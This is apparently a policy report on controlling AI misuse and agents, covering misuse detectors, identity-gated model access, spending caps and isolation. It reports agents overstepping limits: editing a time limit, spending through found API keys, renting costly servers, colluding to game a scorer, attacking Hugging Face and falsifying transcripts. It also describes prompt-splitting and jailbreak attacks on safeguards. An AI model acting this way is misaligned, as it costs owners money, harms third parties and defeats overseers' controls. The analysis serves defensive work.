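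The researchers first tested a detector that judged each prompt separately. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The detector scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After training on examples of each attack, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

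They then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts. Their system keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history, across all sessions, and gives them to a second model to judge together. If it kept only the most recent prompts, an attacker could push the harmful ones out of view by sending enough harmless ones. In simulations with histories of 10 to 400 prompts, the system raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one.

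Even the better version raised many false alarms. In one test, only 1% of an attacker's prompts were harmful, and the researchers tuned the system to catch 90% of attackers. Of its alerts, 13% were correct, compared with 1.5% for a detector that judged prompts one at a time. The paper calls the other 87% the false-positive rate, but it is presumably the share of alerts that were wrong, since the two figures add up to 100% in every test. A provider that banned everyone the system flagged would ban nearly seven honest users for each attacker, and probably more on a real service, where attackers are likely to be rarer. Such alerts are better suited to triggering a temporary limit and a review.

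The system also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's prompts to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that the attacker would have to keep opening accounts and finding new payment methods or ways through verification, and that the switching may itself look unusual. As evidence that action against accounts can work, they cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by identifying and banning the attackers' accounts. The attackers had divided their work into plausible requests, though Anthropic's report doesn't specify how they spread the activity among their accounts.

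Brown and colleagues suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain, such as by strengthening identity or payment checks. The benefit depends on the attacker's budget. If an attacker sends each part of a twelve-part question from a new account, the detector can only assess each prompt in isolation. A hundred such questions would take 1,200 accounts, which cost $1,200 at $1 each and $12,000 at $10 each. The higher price might deter an individual but would hardly deter a company that wants to copy a leading model, since 24,000 accounts at that price would cost only $240,000.

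## What AI agents have done on reaching a limit

A person who uses up an allowance can open another account or buy access from a reseller, but an agent can use only what it can reach from the machine it runs on, which may be more than its owner realises. In cases from 2024 to 2026, one agent tried to extend its own time limit, another spent money through API keys that its owner had left accessible, and hundreds more worked together although each had a separate budget. The evidence for these cases ranges from a single forum post to an outside investigation of more than a thousand transcripts.

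### The AI Scientist's time limit

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes a paper about it for roughly $15. It changes a working program to test an idea, then runs the program and records the results. When a run fails or takes too long, the system gets up to four attempts to fix the code.

Sakana AI reported that when some experiments run by its AI Scientist system hit the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to allow itself more time instead of making the experiments run faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened.

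*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a commentary on the announcement, presents the first incident as an AI deliberately removing a restriction on its computing resources. A reader who had studied the published code objected in the comments. In Sakana AI's screenshot, the time limit appears to be in the experiment file, which the system had instructions to edit. As far as the reader could tell, the system had no instructions to leave the limit alone. In the published version, a separate program enforces the time limit, and the AI Scientist can't change that program.

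The objection isn't conclusive, because the screenshot doesn't match any of the published logs and seems to come from an earlier version, which may have had different instructions. But Sakana AI doesn't mention a rule against changing the limit either, and without one it is hard to call the edit a violation. There is little reason to doubt the edit happened, since the company reported it about its own product. Whatever the reason for the edit, the time limit was a weak control, because the system could try to remove it with an ordinary edit to a file it was already working on.

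### A coding agent with two ways to pay

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a more expensive case. In July 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and the user told each one to keep working until it finished its batch. The instructions ruled out the ChatGPT website. They didn't mention OpenAI's API, which OpenAI bills separately, because the user had no plan to use it.

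One session wrote programs that sent its work to OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API, using keys that the user's application needed. The programs read the keys from a settings file a few folders above the session's own folder. On 19 July they made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The account automatically bought more credit three times. Google also charged for its share, but the user couldn't tell how much of that bill came from the agent because the application used the same key.

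Codex's own log contained none of these requests, since separate programs had made them. The user found out from the billing page.

OpenAI's charges for July were $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600. If the roughly $359 that didn't come from the programs was charged earlier in the month, a hard cap would have stopped them after about $241. The limit may only have triggered a warning, because according to Baker, OpenAI restored its hard caps three days after this spending.

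The user says the session wrote the programs after reaching its subscription limit, but the evidence for this order is weak. The transcript line numbers cited in the post place the first program at the very beginning and the message about the limit at the very end, more than 4,400 lines later. Codex also needs inference to write a program, which a session with no quota left can't get. The session may have reached an earlier limit that the excerpts don't show. Otherwise, it wrote the programs while it still had quota, and was choosing a paid route that its instructions didn't forbid rather than getting around a limit.

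The spending is better documented. The user describes a billing export, invoices and screenshots that agree with one another. OpenAI's support staff, as quoted in the post, confirmed that calls of this kind count as API use, which explains the charges but doesn't establish what the agent did. OpenAI employees replied on the forum that they were reviewing the case, then closed the thread without publishing any findings, so this remains one user's account.

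### A server bill with no limit to stop it

In May 2026 somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network whose members mostly use small rented servers. InfoQ reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment. It then ran the same set-up repeatedly, duplicating everything. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

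People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job, and the amount originally billed would have paid for that server for almost 109 years.

Nobody had set a limit on what the agent could rent, so it didn't evade one, and a token quota wouldn't have applied to the servers. InfoQ's account is second-hand and relies on the network engineer Lan Tian, who documented the case. It includes exact amounts but little about the agent's reasoning. Narrower permissions would have worked with the same agent, though the owner concluded, according to the chat logs, that "next time a better agent is needed".

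### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way, which the designers hadn't intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, each with its own isolated environment and budget. But they all got software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another.

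The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to fool the program that scored the exercises. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private data there, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

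The agents didn't need the attack to cheat. They had worked out the correct answers within hours of starting their message board, but didn't rely on them because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

The agents in effect pooled their budgets, although METR reports no transfer of budget between them. The agent that started the message board handed its work to another agent that had the same task and much more budget left. Running out of budget apparently didn't end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR thinks some outside process shut them down before their budgets ran out. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

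This is the best-documented of the four cases. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They couldn't read that much text themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse it. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, which included the sizes of the agents' budgets.

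### Misunderstanding, training or evasion

The agents in these cases may have misunderstood what people wanted. This explanation fits the AI Scientist well. Another commenter compared it to a junior engineer who extends a time limit to make a failing test pass, believing that only passing matters. The instructions also said "we will run the command" after each change, and the system may have written self-starting code because it took this to mean that its code should run the command. Misunderstanding also fits the Codex case, because an agent given a list of forbidden methods might reasonably treat the rest as allowed. The user had expected Codex to stop before spending money because Claude Code had always done so, but nobody had told Codex about this expectation.

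Training probably contributes too. When developers reward agents for finishing tasks, agents that try another route after one fails will usually score better than those that give up. Customers usually want this persistence. In the forum discussion, one Codex user said the agent tries several ways of connecting to GitHub when the first doesn't work. The user who got the bill agreed that this was useful, but pointed out that none of those alternatives costs money. An agent may have learned to treat a paid service as another alternative of the same kind.

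This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from these cases. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which could help explain why so many joined in.

The agents at Hugging Face were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so misunderstanding can't explain most of what happened. One agent noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

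METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunities as they arose | 44 |
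| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. None of the categories is about getting a larger budget, and some agents gave up the budget they had. One agent agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will knowingly break rules to complete a task, and possibly to help other agents, but much weaker evidence that they try to escape usage limits as a goal in itself.

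The Codex user argues that the two July incidents had the same cause and points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both. But METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to a different model, which OpenAI had built for research and did not intend to release.

A developer could test these explanations by repeating the Codex job and explicitly telling the agent to stop at the usage limit and not use any paid service. If the agent obeyed, the original problem was probably that it lacked this instruction. If it carried on, the developer would have to look for the cause in its training. The user has since added a similar rule to every task but hasn't reported a test. Such a rule takes almost no effort to add and probably helps, though the Hugging Face agents also had clear instructions.

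An operator can strengthen its limits without settling the question. The cases suggest that, whatever the agent's reasons, a usage limit fails when the agent can edit it, when another paid route is open, or when the limit applies to each agent but not to the group.

### When the agent can edit the limit

Sakana AI's published code enforces the time limit from a program that the agent can't change, which is the right remedy for an editable limit. The company also recommends running the AI Scientist in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the internet and storage. The storage restriction matters because a time limit doesn't control how much an agent saves. In one run, the AI Scientist saved a copy of its results at every step and filled nearly a terabyte.

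None of the cases here shows an agent altering a provider's count of the agent's usage. The AI Scientist edited a limit in its experiment code. In the Codex session, the agent left the subscription's counter alone and used a separately billed service. METR doesn't report that any agent raised its own budget.

The closest example is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents falsified records. They found ways to make their transcripts show one action while the system carried out another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the instances it saw were small tests. An operator enforcing a limit by counting the actions in those transcripts could have gotten the wrong count.

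A counter on the provider's own servers is harder to tamper with, but only while those servers are secure. METR examined the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date. METR therefore can't say whether agents tampered with anything in that infrastructure, including usage records.

### When another paid route is open

If an agent can reach k paid services, with spending caps of Q₁ to Qₖ, the most it can spend is

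Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₖ

plus whatever late billing lets through. Suppose a developer's agent runs on a $200 subscription, and the same computer holds keys for two APIs with caps of $600 and $300. The agent can spend $1,100. If the computer also holds credentials for a cloud account with no cap, there is no maximum, however strict the other three limits are.

Removing the spare credentials reduces the maximum to $200, and also works if a cap turns out to be only a warning. The Codex user disabled the keys in the settings file, looked for other copies, stopped the running sessions and replaced the keys. A more lasting solution, which another forum user suggested, is to run the agent under its own user account on the computer, without permission to open the owner's files.

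If an agent needs a paid service for its task, the owner can give it a separate key with its own hard cap. The separate key also lets the owner see how much the agent spent, which the Codex user couldn't work out for Gemini.

An agent with open access to the internet may find keys that don't belong to its owner. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to independent researchers, agents apparently built by OpenAI searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict which sites the agent can reach, because removing keys from one computer doesn't remove keys exposed on the web.

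An approval prompt prevents unapproved spending only if every payment has to go through it. According to the Codex user, Codex asks a person whether to wait or pay when the subscription runs out, and nobody chose to pay. The programs the agent had written bypassed this prompt because they called the APIs directly. A spending cap on the API key would have applied to them. Some of the forum users wanted each approval to cover a fixed sum for one task, since people tend to click through a simple yes-or-no prompt.

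For cloud services, InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account that refuses requests for large servers. This prevents the expense, while a control that relies on billing data may act a day late. The restriction would have blocked the five large servers in the DN42 case. An agent that keeps repeating its set-up could still rent a hundred small servers, so the account also needs a limit on their number.

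### When the limit doesn't apply to the group

A budget for each agent doesn't limit a large project if agents can pass work to one another. Suppose each agent has b tokens and uses h of them to read the previous agent's notes and write its own. A project that needs C tokens then takes

C / (b − h)

agents, rounded up. If the project needs 100 million tokens, each agent has 10 million, and the notes take 1 million, it takes 12 agents.

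AISI saw no model complete its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would probably stop a single agent, but four such agents sharing notes would together have 36 million tokens for the attack itself. This optimistically assumes that the notes preserve everything the next agent needs. The Hugging Face agents sometimes duplicated work or interfered with one another, so a group can achieve less than a single agent with the same total budget.

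A group of agents can achieve more than a lone agent. Coordinators recruited agents that were almost out of budget and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. A lone agent's run would have ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't have learned what happened next. An agent in a group could arrange for that information to reach the others. METR believes that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

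An agent that can start copies of itself creates the same problem without any messages. The AI Scientist's code kept starting new copies of itself, and a time limit on each copy wouldn't have limited the number of copies or the total computing time they used.

METR's investigation didn't cover remedies, but one that follows from these cases is a collective budget, shared by all the agents working for one owner and any copies they start. A thousand agents capped at $50 each could spend $50,000 in total, while a collective cap of $5,000 would hold them to a tenth of that. Individual caps would still limit how much a single faulty agent could spend.

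A collective budget probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had intended to run all of those agents. If it gave 20,000 agents $50 each, for example, the collective budget would have to be $1 million, and the 700 attackers could spend at most $35,000, or 3.5% of it. A collective budget stops a group from growing beyond what its owner planned, but it doesn't reveal when agents spend planned money on something else. For that, the operator has to keep the agents apart or monitor them.

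Smaller shared budgets might have helped a little. If OpenAI had given all the agents on each exercise one shared budget, the founder of the message board would have gained nothing by handing its work to a duplicate with more budget left. The larger projects would still have gone ahead, because they brought together agents from many different exercises.

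## Access granted by identity and trust

An access-level control decides who may use a model or feature at all, rather than how much they may use it. A token budget, even one that a thousand agents share, lets its holder use every token on the most dangerous thing the model can do. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld some of their models' abilities from ordinary accounts and gave them only to people and organisations they had checked.

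An identity or trust check differs from a subscription tier because a user who fails the check can't get past it by paying more. A Claude subscriber who moves from the $20 plan to the $200 plan gets far more use, but the safeguards on what the model will do stay the same.

The idea is older than the current programs. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an approach in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, instead of publishing it. The developer can then restrict dangerous uses while allowing safe ones, and users can't remove the restrictions by modifying the model. Every hosted service has this basic structure. An identity check lets the developer set different restrictions for different people.

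### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to individuals and organisations it has vetted.

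Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards could block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Some of those requests were harmless, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false positives. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government.

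Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but anyone willing to pay could use it. The same report says that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Any usage limit that ordinary customers would accept would probably allow a job that short, whereas the safeguards on Fable are meant to block such requests from the start.

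### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI began with a small pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it expanded the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. In August it announced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Many defenders had complained that models refused their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

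The two levels remove different safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and also runs separate programs that screen what users ask. Daybreak Blue removes the screening for cybersecurity work but keeps the ordinary model, which still refuses some requests. Daybreak Red provides a different model that is trained for security research and refuses less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

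| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber screening | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, previous model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, August model | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program, and the other versions refused. Cookies often hold session tokens, so a tool like this would be useful to people who resell stolen AI access.

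Blue adds more than the table suggests. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up and a security hobbyist, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to look for flaws in code he had studied before. After two hours he had found a severe flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that the software's maintainers have since fixed it. OpenAI's test measures how often the model answers requests that look offensive, and a request to find bugs may not look offensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. "Exactly" may be too strong, since turning a flaw into a working attack can take a lot of extra work, but the boundary between Blue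 and Red is clearly less sharp than the percentages imply.

OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to release the model but reserve advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, then extend that access through Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers got it first and that all approved Red customers would have it over the following weeks.

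### How a customer gets access

Suppose a consultant wants to use Daybreak to test a client's network. She applies, and OpenAI verifies her identity. She makes a legal attestation and agrees to restrictions on use that tie her access to a stated purpose. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. If her authorised work includes developing exploits, she can request Red.

Approved users must meet further conditions. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI also monitors cyber tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do. It still restricts requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, even for Red customers.

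Companies that want to build Daybreak into a security product go through a longer process. OpenAI reviews the company's application and discusses the intended use, then its engineers help build and validate the product, including its safeguards. The company can then use the restricted models in work for its own customers. OpenAI presents this as a way for organisations to benefit from the models without running a specialised AI program. OpenAI also has to check only one security company instead of its hundreds of clients, though it then relies on that company to keep each job within permitted limits.

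Checks can also reduce a customer's access without closing the account. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and looks at more of those users' history when monitoring them.

Losing approval probably hurts an abuser more than losing an ordinary account. Someone with thousands of false accounts can replace a banned one for a dollar or so, but replacing an approved account requires another identity that passes the check. How much harder that is depends on the check.

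### Checks that a criminal could pass

Justicz told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue simply by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. A criminal could upload a stolen or forged licence, or pay somebody with a clean record to apply. Even a genuine licence shows only who the applicant is, not what they plan to do or whether the network they want to test is theirs. The attestation covers those questions, but it is a promise and mainly deters people a court could reach.

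A company could learn how well its checks work by counting the approved users it later catches abusing their access. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor *Path to Astra* gives this figure or the number of applicants OpenAI rejects. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether approved users rarely abuse their access or whether OpenAI rarely detects it.

The check also fails if a thief takes over an approved account, and that risk grows with the number of accounts. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 26% with 300 accounts and 95% with 3,000. If hardware keys reduce the 0.1% to 0.01%, the figure for 3,000 accounts falls to 26%. These rates are invented, but they show why a program that grows from a pilot to thousands of members needs much better account security to keep the same overall risk. Fernholz reports that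 OpenAI puts Daybreak's membership in the "thousands".

The theft of METR's key shows that even an expert organisation can lose a credential, so the approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber is a useful second defence.

A spending cap can limit the damage if someone steals an approved account. Fernholz reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and found 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 each. At that rate, a thief could find about 158 potential issues a month under a $200,000 cap and about 8 under a $10,000 cap. The thief may want only one good flaw, so a cap is a poor substitute for keeping the account secure. It still makes sense to have both, and approved customers can be very heavy users. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which is enough for 3,000 attempts at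 AISI's simulated network attack at 100 million tokens each.

### Refusing everyone else

An access check protects nothing if ordinary users can get the public model to do the same work. OpenAI tested Astra on requests designed to get past its restrictions on cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of them, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but the other 8.5% still got through.

Suppose that OpenAI has a 20% chance of detecting each attempt and closes the account as soon as it detects one. If 41% of attempts succeed, as the figure for Sol would suggest, the earlier formula gives an attacker a 78% chance of getting at least one answer before the ban. At Astra's 8.5%, the chance is 32%.

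The real chance of getting past the safeguards may be lower, because the 91.5% appears to measure only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also runs classifiers around it. The chance may be higher for someone who invents new methods instead of reusing those in the test. A complete attack may also need dozens of answers. Still, the public version of a restricted model always has some of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so only the safeguards keep a Fable customer from using Mythos's abilities.

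That makes it harder to classify this control as soft or hard. It removes the means of doing harm from users who can't defeat the safeguards, whatever their quota, but not from users who can. Keeping a specially trained model such as GPT-6 Cyber on a separate service is a firmer control, because no prompt sent to the public model will produce an answer from the restricted one, although the public model may be nearly as capable.

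### What an approved customer's agent may do

The identity check and any signed terms apply to a person or an organisation, not to the agent that does the work. An honest customer using a capable agent with fewer safeguards could therefore cause an incident by accident. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests from the hardest exercises in ExploitGym. Agents could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. International Business Times reports that, without the safety instructions OpenAI adds on deployment, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber.

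At those rates, 10,000 runs would produce 551 and 7 violations, respectively. OpenAI produced all these figures itself, and agents may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Even if the lower rate holds in practice, a customer as large as NATO could see violations regularly, and the identity check would not affect any of them.

OpenAI therefore tells Daybreak customers to run security work in isolation, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems the agent may touch. It strongly encourages those who use Codex to turn on automatic review, in which a separate check examines actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. These are recommendations, so a customer who passed every identity check may still run the agent with full access to a company network.

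### Customer checks by cloud companies

Someone refused by every AI company may still be able to rent computers and run an open-weight model. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers, the companies that rent out chips, to verify customers who develop advanced AI. They modelled this on anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers. Ansari places the proposal alongside later work by Heim and colleagues, who suggest that compute providers could also keep records, secure the systems they host and enforce rules by cutting off violators.

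In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

Both the proposal and the draft rule were mainly about training. A company that trains a large model rents thousands of chips for weeks, so a provider has few such customers and plenty of time to check them. Ansari points out that inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software. A provider can't check an identity document for each request when 4,000 arrive every minute.

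Daybreak avoids this problem by checking the customer once and attaching the result to the account. A cloud company could do the same, but it would often be further removed from the person using the model. If it rents chips to a business that serves a model to 10,000 people, it can verify the business but not its users. The business would have to check them itself, and the cloud company would have to trust those checks or inspect the business's records.

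### Privacy

Verified customers give up some privacy for access, and ordinary customers may have to as well. Forrester reports that Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention of traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester also warns security leaders that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely connected.

Customers have reason to worry, since a security team's conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws, and a 30-day record of those conversations would be a valuable target for a thief or an intelligence agency. Ansari cites research by Bernabei and colleagues on privacy obstacles to governing computing power, and adds that the obstacles are greater for inference because monitoring individual requests reveals much more about a user than monitoring a training run.

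A provider needs to retain requests to recognise an attack spread over many that look harmless. Identity checks alone don't remove this need, since approved users can also turn out to be malicious. But a provider could keep the records for detecting misuse separate from those that reveal a customer's identity, and join them only after an alert. A thief would then get less from either set, but the provider would respond more slowly.

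### Small researchers

O'Shei says that restricting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers gives large companies a head start while leaving independent maintainers of open-source software exposed. Those companies depend on the maintainers' code, but the maintainers lack corporate security budgets. He accepts that the restriction gains time but objects to who benefits.

OpenAI's early users partly support his point. They include large companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, but also Mozilla, which maintains open-source software. OpenAI told Fernholz that it wants to expand Daybreak dramatically, including to independent researchers and open-source maintainers. Blue already accepts individuals, as Justicz's case shows.

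OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. The money is for people who protect essential services, so it helps a water company that can't afford the models, but it doesn't obviously help a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software.

Maintainers can benefit from restricted models without using them. OpenAI gave Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. But maintainers still have to review the reports, and Fernholz describes defenders who feel that AI companies have given them more work than they have the resources to do.

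Stricter checks would exclude more honest people. If 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious, a check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones admits 10 attackers and turns away 495 honest people. A stricter check that stops 95% but rejects 15% of the honest applicants keeps out five more attackers and 990 more honest people. Those rejected are likely to be people without an employer or a professional record to support their application. Justicz, a hobbyist, might have been one of them, and the Ubuntu flaw might have gone unreported for longer.

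A light check for Blue and a heavier one for Red is a sensible compromise if Blue is less dangerous. Justicz's two-hour discovery is evidence that hobbyists should have access to Blue, but also that a photo of a driver's licence may be too weak a check.

### Who decides

The companies choose whom to trust, and they don't always disclose who has access to their most restricted models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's first testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Secrecy is reasonable because thieves could use a list of names to choose which accounts to steal, but it also prevents a security company from finding out whether a competitor got access first.

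OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these decisions. According to Fortune, it considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue. This could lead it to admit valuable customers too readily, or to favour them over researchers who spend little. The company would reply that it has a reason to be careful, because an incident involving an approved customer would damage that business.

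Approved users have little control over what their access lets them do. Justicz says that OpenAI appears to have made Daybreak Blue less useful for finding flaws since he joined. A provider may need to make such a change quickly after discovering misuse, so it would be unwise to always require advance notice. The provider could still publish its approval criteria and the number of applicants it rejects, and let an outside reviewer hear appeals, without naming any customers.

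## Isolation, shutdown and hardware controls compared with usage limits

Usage limits and identity checks need a provider between the model and the person using it. A capable system can also run without one, so the available controls depend largely on where it runs: on a provider's servers for a customer, inside the company that developed it, or on someone else's hardware. Customer quotas apply only in the first case.

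### On a provider's servers

A quota won't stop a customer's agent from deleting a company's live database by mistake, because one short command is enough to do it. The provider can suspend the account, but only after somebody notices a problem, and by then the data is gone. If the customer has isolated the agent by giving it a copy of the database and no password for the live one, the command destroys only the copy.

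In this example, isolation works even if the agent does very little and no one is watching, but it also makes the agent less useful. An agent without a network connection can't book a flight or answer an email, and many customers pay for agents that do these things.

### Inside the developer's company

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. Working around the clock, they would do 720,000 hours of work a day, as much as one employee working 2,000 hours a year would do in 360 years. With that many agents, even rare faults happen often. If one agent in 100,000 does something seriously wrong on a given day, such an event will happen about every three days.

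No customer quota covers this work. A developer can set budgets for its own agents, as OpenAI did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no outside company can stop it from raising them. The closest thing to a quota is the allocation of chips. A job that gets 64 chips for 24 hours can use at most 1,536 chip-hours. But companies allocate chips to get research done quickly, so an important project is likely to get a large share.

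A developer can also restrict what it uses a model for. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic now requires restricted-access computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is also testing a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the state of the art and using that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

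This acts as a rate limit on generations of models. If a new model needs D days to help build its successor, and the wait lasts w days, each generation takes D + w days. When D is 60, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days and reduces the number of generations a year by 19%. If AI later shortens D to 7 days, the same wait reduces the number by two-thirds. However fast the research becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six.

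The wait doesn't prevent an older model from working on the next generation in the meantime. Anthropic can also change the rule at any time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's choice of 14 days, rather than the period Amodei recommends, to pressure from investors and competitors.

### How isolation works

An operator can isolate an agent thoroughly by removing its network route to the outside, withholding credentials for other services, and running it on machines that hold nothing else of value.

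OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of containment around the models the company is training. A sandbox limits what the model may do. The sandbox runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one it runs on. Network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Since models still have to learn to browse, OpenAI built an "offline world" from saved web pages.

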